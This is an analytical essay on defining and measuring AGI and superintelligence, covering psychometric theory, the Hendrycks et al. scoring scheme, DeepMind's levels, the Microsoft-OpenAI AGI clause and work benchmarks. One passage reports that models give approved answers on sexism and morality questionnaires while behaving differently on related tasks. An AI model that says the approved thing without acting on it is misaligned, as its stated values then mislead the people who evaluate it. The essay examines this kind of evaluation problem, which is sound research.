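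In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet had argued against the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He thought that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so a better brain alone would soon run into other limits. Most people with exceptionally high IQs do not make exceptional discoveries. He also pointed out that science already improves itself by producing better research tools. Yet it has needed exponentially more people and money to maintain what he considered roughly steady progress, because each discovery makes the next one harder and new bottlenecks keep appearing.

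The comparison with science is the better part of this argument because it is based on a real self-improving system. It is weaker as a forecast for AI, since a company can copy a program in a way that a society cannot copy its best scientists. The point about IQ concerns differences between people, which may be small compared with those between people and possible machines.

Chollet has changed his mind about what current methods can do. In 2019 he compared deep learning to a look-up table, and after o3 he wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". His case against an intelligence explosion is separate, because a system can learn new tasks well without being able to speed up its own development indefinitely. In a September 2026 post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize listed recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation as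 subjects for the next generation of tests.

A system could score poorly on Chollet's formula and still be very dangerous if its developers had used enormous amounts of data to give it superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design. His measure would be a better guide to how such a system might cope with a defence it had never encountered.

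## Scoring machines against human abilities

Chollet's formula averages over a set of tasks that somebody has to choose. Psychologists have worked on that choice for human testing for more than a century, by giving the same people many tests and studying how their scores correlate. Some AI researchers now use the psychologists' list of human abilities to check which ones a machine has.

### From one factor to a hierarchy

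In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared English schoolchildren's standing in Classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well at one of these tended to do well at the others. The correlation was 0.83 between Classics and French and 0.66 between Classics and pitch discrimination, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in nearly every large set of mental tests.

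Spearman explained the correlations between mental test scores with a simple model. Every score depends partly on a general factor, *g*, and partly on something specific to the test. A test's loading is the strength of its link with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Researchers can check the model by splitting four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations, which should give the same result however the tests are paired. If the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, pairing the tests in order gives correlations of 0.72 and 0.42, while pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 0.63 and 0.48. Both products are about 0.302. Real scores often came close to this pattern, and Spearman took *g* to be a real cause, a kind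 of mental energy.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind consists of 100 small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses 60 elements and another uses 50, they will share about 30, which gives a correlation of 30/√(60 × 50), or about 0.55. This equals √0.6 × √0.5, so Spearman's product rule holds even though this mind has no general ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson.

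On either of these accounts, *g* is a useful summary of someone's scores, as a share index is of a stock market, but not their cause. All three theories predict the correlations, so the correlations alone can't settle the dispute. The dispute matters for AI because engineers would have one thing to improve if *g* were a single cause, but not if it were only a summary.

Spearman's model also failed to explain why similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly than a single factor allows. Raymond Cattell and John Horn therefore distinguished several broad abilities, starting with fluid reasoning about new problems and crystallised knowledge from past learning. John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of data sets and published a three-level hierarchy in 1993. Psychologists later merged the two schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests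 now follow. The theory puts *g* at the top, although Horn never accepted a general factor. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one standard version, including smell and touch, and more than 80 narrow ones below them.

AI researchers have had a similar debate about general intelligence in machines, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes, but mostly without referring to the psychologists' debate.

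### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score machines against human abilities. It defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who did much to create the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. They chose ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. They left out physical abilities such as movement and touch because they wanted to measure only the mind.

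| Ability | Examples of what testers check | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Counting letters, answering questions about long documents, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, competition algebra, multivariable calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, finding patterns, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
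| Working memory | Reordering a list, comparing tunes, following a whole film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, a face or a procedure days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Naming objects, rotating shapes, making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing noisy speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
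| Speed | Reading, arithmetic, reaction time, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time. Many of the points depend on pass marks. A model gets both points for arithmetic if it solves more than 95% of the GSM8K word problems without having memorised them. Its science points require the top grade in at least two of the physics, chemistry and biology exams that American high-school students take for college credit.

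Testers measure induction (working out a rule from examples) with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. They give the puzzles once in words and once as pictures. On each version, a model gets no points for scoring below the human median, one for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two for scoring higher. GPT-5 got two of the four possible points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top models do better than most people on the version in words but worse than most on the pictures. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, takes this as a sign that the models now have more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them.

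A model that narrowly misses a pass mark can get no points. For example, a model must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks to earn the two points for visual reasoning. One of the benchmarks is SPACE, a set of spatial puzzles. On part of it, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o a year earlier and an average of 88.9% for people. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, the same as GPT-4, which could not process images.

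The zero for long-term memory storage reflects a more complete failure. A tester might give the model a 3,000-word story, a phone number or a named cipher, then 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask about the material in a new session with search tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 stop learning when their training ends, and they lose what they pick up in a conversation when the next one begins. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia". Users often hide the problem by pasting everything relevant back into the conversation, which works for a document but becomes slow and expensive for weeks of work.

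A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, and few graduates would achieve it. It takes competition mathematics, a sense of rhythm, a good memory for films and a result at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also leaves open whether an ability counts if the model shows it only when prompted in the right way.

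In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the 2023 and 2025 scores. Newer models would surely score higher on reasoning, since those tests resemble the ARC puzzles and games that GPT-6.2 has nearly mastered. Memory is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games and read them later, and scorers would have to decide whether such notes are part of the model's memory or an external tool.

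### Adding up the scores

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, which sounds close to human level. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is even more sensitive to low scores.

| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
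|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten scores as the total, but warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean should go, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati uses a family of averages,

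AGI_p = ( (s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 )^(1/p)

where the s's are the ten scores and p controls how much a strength can offset a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. As p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

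*From Checklists to Clusters* keeps the ordinary average but changes the weights. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests, as an illustration, 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed, partly because reasoning has a higher loading on *g* in people. Applying those weights to the published scores gives these totals:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, arithmetic mean (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 27% | 57% |
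| Unequal weights, arithmetic mean (*From Checklists to Clusters*) | 30% | 64% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 (Fourati) | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

The weights make much less difference than the kind of average. Fourati is right that a mind without memory is not most of the way to a human one, but stricter averages are very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero, where tests are least precise. Fourati also has to replace zeros with a tiny positive number so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole average to zero. With that number, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If the number were a hundred times larger, though still tiny, the mean would be about 25%.

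Strict averages also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. Older versions of CHC theory treat memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If you merge the two, GPT-5 scores 20% on the combined ability. With nine abilities instead of ten, its geometric mean rises from zero to about 54%, while its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%.

As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its stricter score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities measure different things. A simulation gives a more useful result. Fourati raised GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% and changed nothing else. The stricter score rose substantially, while the arithmetic mean can rise by only three points. A developer trying to raise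 the stricter score would therefore work on memory first.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Two years before this definition, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme similar to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It rates systems on two axes, performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the scheme's definitions of performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities compared with people at a given task, and of generality as their "breadth", the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level.

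The performance levels run from "Emerging" through "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman" (better than all humans). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a virtuoso narrow system. The general systems of about 2024 were only emerging AGI. Rating performance and generality separately shows that AlphaGo was far better than a chatbot at Go but far worse at nearly everything else, which a single score would hide.

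This scheme classes systems as either narrow or general, and a general system has to reach its level on most tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way division and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Because the scheme requires only "most" tasks, a system can also fail completely at something important, such as remembering what happened the day before, and still count as general.

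DeepMind's next attempt was *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Morris contributed to it, as did Shane Legg, who in 2007 had wanted to measure intelligence without reference to humans. The paper has its own list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The list omits speed because it depends partly on hardware, but the paper recommends measuring it separately.

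Testers would first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using unpublished questions checked by an outside party. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten results. They say a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This in effect makes the lowest score decisive, as Fourati's formula does when p falls without limit.

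"Human level" means something different in each of these schemes, as translation from Latin shows. In "Levels of AGI", a competent system has to match the median person who has the skill. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, most of whom know hardly any Latin, so it could beat the median with a vocabulary of a few dozen words. Hendrycks and colleagues would not test Latin, because they count only what well-educated people commonly know.

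In the DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues also take up the question of Astra's notebook. They would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test of memory, because looking up historical events online tests how well a system searches. At a minimum, the researchers would require that people in the comparison group get the same tools.

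For now, the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose a test's questions and decide what its scores mean by studying how a particular group of people answers, and a language model doesn't belong to that group.

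They express the problem with a model much like Spearman's. The score on question i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait that the test should measure, λ_i is the question's loading on it, α_i is a constant and ε_i is noise. Comparing two groups is fair only if members with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check for it before comparing, say, speakers of different languages. Repeating a list of digits backwards shows the difficulty. In people, success at this goes with success at reasoning, so the question has a fair loading on *g*. A few lines of code can do it perfectly for a million digits and reason about nothing.

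A model can get a humanlike score on a personality test while ignoring the content of the questions. On one common test, average human scores lie near the middle of a five-point scale. Some questions are reversed, so agreeing that you are talkative raises your extraversion score and agreeing that you are quiet lowers it. A model that answers "4" to both gets 4 on the first and, after reversal, 2 on the second, for a humanlike average of 3. Sühr and colleagues note that models trained to follow instructions do answer this way.

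There is also evidence that scores on human questionnaires can mislead about how models behave. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that models' rankings on the tests did not match their rankings by behaviour on related tasks. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. These tests measure attitudes, and a model can easily give the approved answer without acting on it. The result is less damaging for tests of ability, because the solution to a logic puzzle is harder to fake.

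Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They accept that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tasks but may not predict an AI's. They therefore weight abilities equally, taking no position on which matter most in a machine. They treat Raven's matrices as a direct measure of abstract reasoning, not as a stand-in for intelligence as a whole. To guard against memorised answers, they recommend rephrasing questions or using similar new ones.

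This is a good defence of the individual scores as reports of what a model can do. A model that cannot recall a phone number two days later has that limitation whether or not its memory resembles ours. The defence is weaker for their further claim to test whether AI has the same underlying abilities as people, which would need the kind of evidence that Sühr and colleagues require. It also does little to support the total, because someone who is agnostic about how much each ability matters has little reason to think that 57% means just over halfway. Olawale Salaudeen, a researcher at MIT, is an author of both papers, and their positions are compatible if readers take the individual scores seriously but give the total little weight.

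### Above the human range

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. Percentiles have the same limit, since a system cannot beat more than 100% of the people in a sample. "Levels of AGI" places superintelligence at the superhuman end of its general column but provides no way to measure how far above humans a system is.

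These schemes can therefore show when a system no longer has any serious weaknesses, but they barely measure how far its strengths exceed ours. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. They also list AI that can design a pandemic virus or attack power grids, and note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. A model with no long-term memory might be able to design such a virus or carry out such an attack.

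### What the gaps encourage researchers to build

Khoja and Hiscott ask what kind of advance GPT-5 would need to gain each of its missing points. They expect ordinary engineering to deal with most of them. They suggest that audio has lagged mainly because large companies gave it low priority, since a small start-up had better voice models. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, where passing required no more than 5%, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, which suggests that the problem can be solved. Khoja and Hiscott are less sure about intuitive physics. The best models of 2025 were only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video showed something physically possible, and researchers such as Yann LeCun think this will take more fundamental advances.

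They think long-term memory is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. One possibility is a small add-on network that keeps adjusting itself to new experience while the main model stays fixed. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. To score above 95%, a model would need more than half the points for memory storage, even if it were perfect at everything else.

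In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) trace the uneven profile to the training data. Text and video record what people do, but some of the brain functions behind it are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so models learn them poorly. They propose collecting data about those functions and training models on the process of thinking as well as its results. This could help with skills like planning or noticing one's own mistakes, but it seems less likely to fix the amnesia, since a model that stops learning after training will forget new experiences no matter how good its data was.

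Lasting memory would also make safety testing harder. Evaluators now examine a model before its release and can assume that its weights won't change afterwards. A system that keeps learning from its users could behave differently six months later, so evaluators would have to test it again.

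## Company definitions: contracts, products and research programmes

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on how well a system does that work, whatever abilities it uses, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would test its memory, reasoning and other abilities one by one.

The charter's definition doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most pay. Suppose an economy consists of 60 hours of work at $20 an hour and 40 hours at $50. A machine that took over all the lower-paid work would do 60% of the hours of work, but that work would account for only 37.5% of the pay ($1,200 of $3,200). The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts, whether the machine must outperform an average worker or an expert, and who decides.

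Weighting by pay creates a further problem, because the price of a task tends to fall once machines can do it cheaply. Well-paid work then increasingly becomes work that machines can't do, so a very capable system might never reach "most". Fixing the weights at one year's wages would prevent this, but it would require choosing a year.

Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed a more definite test. According to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), an AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it on the strength of its work without knowing it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI.

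OpenAI's own wording has varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, refers to "automated systems", whereas the charter refers to "highly autonomous" ones. It introduces the mission by quoting the Dartmouth conjecture, which does not mention paid work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a third version, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves "smarter" undefined.

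### What depended on AGI in the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing some "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the definition that determined when those rights would end, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter.

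According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could at first decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare success too early. Musk claimed in court filings that GPT-4 and two of its successors already amounted to a form of AGI. The trial, which concerned whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, did little to settle the matter. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

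Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this financial condition as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

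The $100 billion figure seems to come from the investors' terms. California Insider, reporting from the trial, says Microsoft told its board in a January 2023 memo that its $13 billion investment had a target return of $92 billion. The target was to rise with inflation and, from 2025, by another 20% a year until OpenAI met it. Microsoft's return was therefore probably most of the $100 billion. If the threshold followed the target, the standard for AGI would have doubled in less than four years even if machines' abilities had not changed.

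A definition based on profit makes sense as a contract term. Microsoft would keep its rights until it had been repaid, and profit is much easier to verify than whether a system outperforms people at most work, because companies already keep accounts that auditors can check.

But profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a product can do. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took this as evidence of AGI. A system that could do every office job might earn its owner nothing if rivals sold equally good systems at cost. The threshold therefore has very little construct validity as a measure of intelligence. It is also harder to verify than it first appears, because the reported wording refers to an *ability* to generate profits, which has to be forecast. Fletcher and Khan add that it is unclear how much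 of a company's profit an AI system itself generates.

### The expert panel, and the end of the clause

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) listed what would then depend on the panel's decision:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

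Microsoft would also remain the only cloud company selling direct programming access to OpenAI's models until AGI. Its rights to the models now ran through 2032 and covered any built after AGI, so it would lose less from a declaration of AGI than under the old terms.

The announcement named neither the panel's members nor their criteria. The panel would have had to decide which work counts and how to measure it, with a great deal of money at stake. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20% of its revenue. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold like this may reward delay and vague claims about capability. This fits Microsoft's incentives well, but OpenAI stood to save money by declaring AGI early.

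The panel's role did not last long. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and its verification process were unchanged. On April 27 they amended the agreement again. Microsoft said that OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

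The journalist Alex Heath concludes in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that being able to buy computing power from Microsoft's rivals mattered more to OpenAI than what AGI meant. Aguilera Briones had argued that nobody can apply a contract that depends on AGI until someone defines the term. OpenAI and Microsoft found it easier to stop relying on the term than to define it.

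### Measuring economically valuable work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 come closer to what the charter describes than a profit figure does. OpenAI made GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly desk-based occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients |
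| Time a person needs | About 7 hours on average | About 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 |
| Graders | Professionals in the same occupation, who are not told which work is the model's | Evaluators who compare the AI's work with the freelancer's |
| What counts as success | Graders like the model's work at least as much as the professional's | A reasonable client would accept the work |
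| Best score at release | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (the agent Manus) |

OpenAI chose occupations that account for a large share of wages in the nine biggest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a typical task is to produce a document, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI reported scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 the following March.

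Two tests of paid work, published about a month apart, produced surprisingly different results: almost 48% and 2.5%. The kind of work explains part of the gap. The Remote Labor Index includes freelance projects such as animated videos, architectural plans and small games, which require files that work together and look right. Many attempts failed because files were corrupt or missing. Project length matters too. If a project has ten parts and an agent gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 11% of the time, so a client would reject most of its projects even though most of its work was good.

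GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each test only part of the economy's work, so neither score measures the share of that work AI can do. GDPval gives the model complete instructions and the files it needs, while people at work often have to find out what a client wants or notice that something is missing. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require conversation with the client, and freelance websites are not a representative sample of the economy. Both leave out physical work. The charter's definition raises the question of which work counts, and the benchmarks' makers have in effect answered it by choosing work that is practical to test.

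All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's examples of what Astra can do include laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and animating a car's transmission (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Agents failed at this sort of work in the Remote Labor Index. The examples suggest real progress, but OpenAI chose them, so they don't show how often Astra's work would be accepted.

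### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He had said he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left others to decide for themselves. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the company was not officially calling the model AGI.

It is unclear which definition Brockman had in mind when he said AGI had arrived. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) explains the claim with the charter's definition, while *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) uses the definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer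 triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been less enthusiastic, telling a podcast a few days before the launch that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*).

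Kanchwala reports in *'AGI Has Arrived'* that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived, pointing to Astra and the Nvidia hardware used to train it. Huang had made a similar claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, using Fridman's definition of AGI as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang thought this was already possible because a simple app might briefly become that valuable, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

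Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that she based this on coding, where she considers Claude comparable to Anthropic's best engineers.

These executives could all be right, because they are making different claims. Writing excellent code doesn't meet the charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at *most* valuable work, or the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, who also test memory and hearing. A billion-dollar app would show that an agent could succeed in one market. Brockman's claim comes closest to the charter, but he offered it as a personal view and gave no measurement of how much work Astra does better than people. ARC Prize found that Astra played unfamiliar games better than most people, but still declined to call it AGI.

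### Four programmes called superintelligence

OpenAI was interested in superintelligence before it claimed to have reached AGI. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence.

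The change is visible in OpenAI's official documents. "AGI" appears twelve times in the charter but only twice in the longer *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Altman promises to give "truly general AI" to as many people as possible, and warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. OpenAI is building general models, the data centres to run them, and AI that can do AI research. In October 2025 it set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and for the first time gave earlier models a significant role in supervising the training.

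Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and said this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. By the end of 2025 it had released no product and published almost nothing about its methods. Sutskever explained the goal in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said people are not AGIs in the usual sense, since they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagined a superintelligence that begins like a very bright, eager fifteen-year-old and can learn any job. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, and it gives researchers a definite question to work on: why current models need so many more examples than people do.

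Meta's "personal superintelligence" is mainly a promise about who will benefit. In a July 2025 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, described an AI that knows its user well and helps with the user's own goals, such as creating things or being a better friend. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally, and expected people to use it largely through smart glasses. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that builds general models and a personal agent. An assistant could keep most of the letter's promises without outperforming people at many tasks, because its usefulness to one person depends largely on access to that person's messages, calendar and surroundings.

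The October 2025 terms of the contract allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, and nine days after announcing them it introduced its own superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. He promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within set limits and always serve people. It would often specialise in one domain, and his examples included medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion. An AI that diagnosed diseases far better than any doctor but did nothing else would be a superhuman narrow system in DeepMind's scheme. Suleyman uses "superintelligence" for systems that perform far better than people, whether or not they are general, partly because he regards a general system with a lot of autonomy as harder to control.

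These companies all use the word "superintelligence" for rather different work. Safe Superintelligence needs a better way for AI systems to learn, while Meta's programme also requires consumer products and Microsoft's requires systems that stay within a domain.

### Marketing terms or research goals?

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one. The timing is decent evidence for this. Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the AGI era at a product launch, a little over four months after the word had stopped affecting payments to Microsoft. Huang also had a commercial interest, since his company sold the chips. "Superintelligence" is similarly convenient. AMD's chief executive used it to explain buying World Labs, whose founder is wary of the word. Fletcher and Khan argue more broadly that companies use definitions as political instruments,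 to direct attention to the abilities they want noticed and to put off awkward questions.

The other reading is that the terms help people organise expensive research that has no immediate product. Investors put billions of dollars into Sutskever's company when it had no product to sell. OpenAI's researchers built GDPval to measure progress at valuable work, and in the first results they published, a competitor's model beat their own. OpenAI has also set itself the definite goal of automating AI research, with target dates that it could miss.

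The readings are compatible, since a company can advertise a goal that its researchers sincerely pursue. A reasonable test of how much the definition matters is whether the company must do, or stop doing, something when it applies. The charter contains one such commitment. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because AGI is a "fuzzy thing", nobody can tell when a rival is two years from building it, and if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can now reach it first. Altman's 2026 principles are less specific, stating only an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety before going further.

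A narrower definition did delay Astra's release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests once it realised that Astra might reach this threshold, and then limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could take these steps without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

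## What superintelligence is supposed to exceed

The idea of superintelligence began with a machine that outthinks people at everything. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Some companies now also use "superintelligence" for personal assistants and AI systems that specialize in medicine.

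### Good's intelligence explosion

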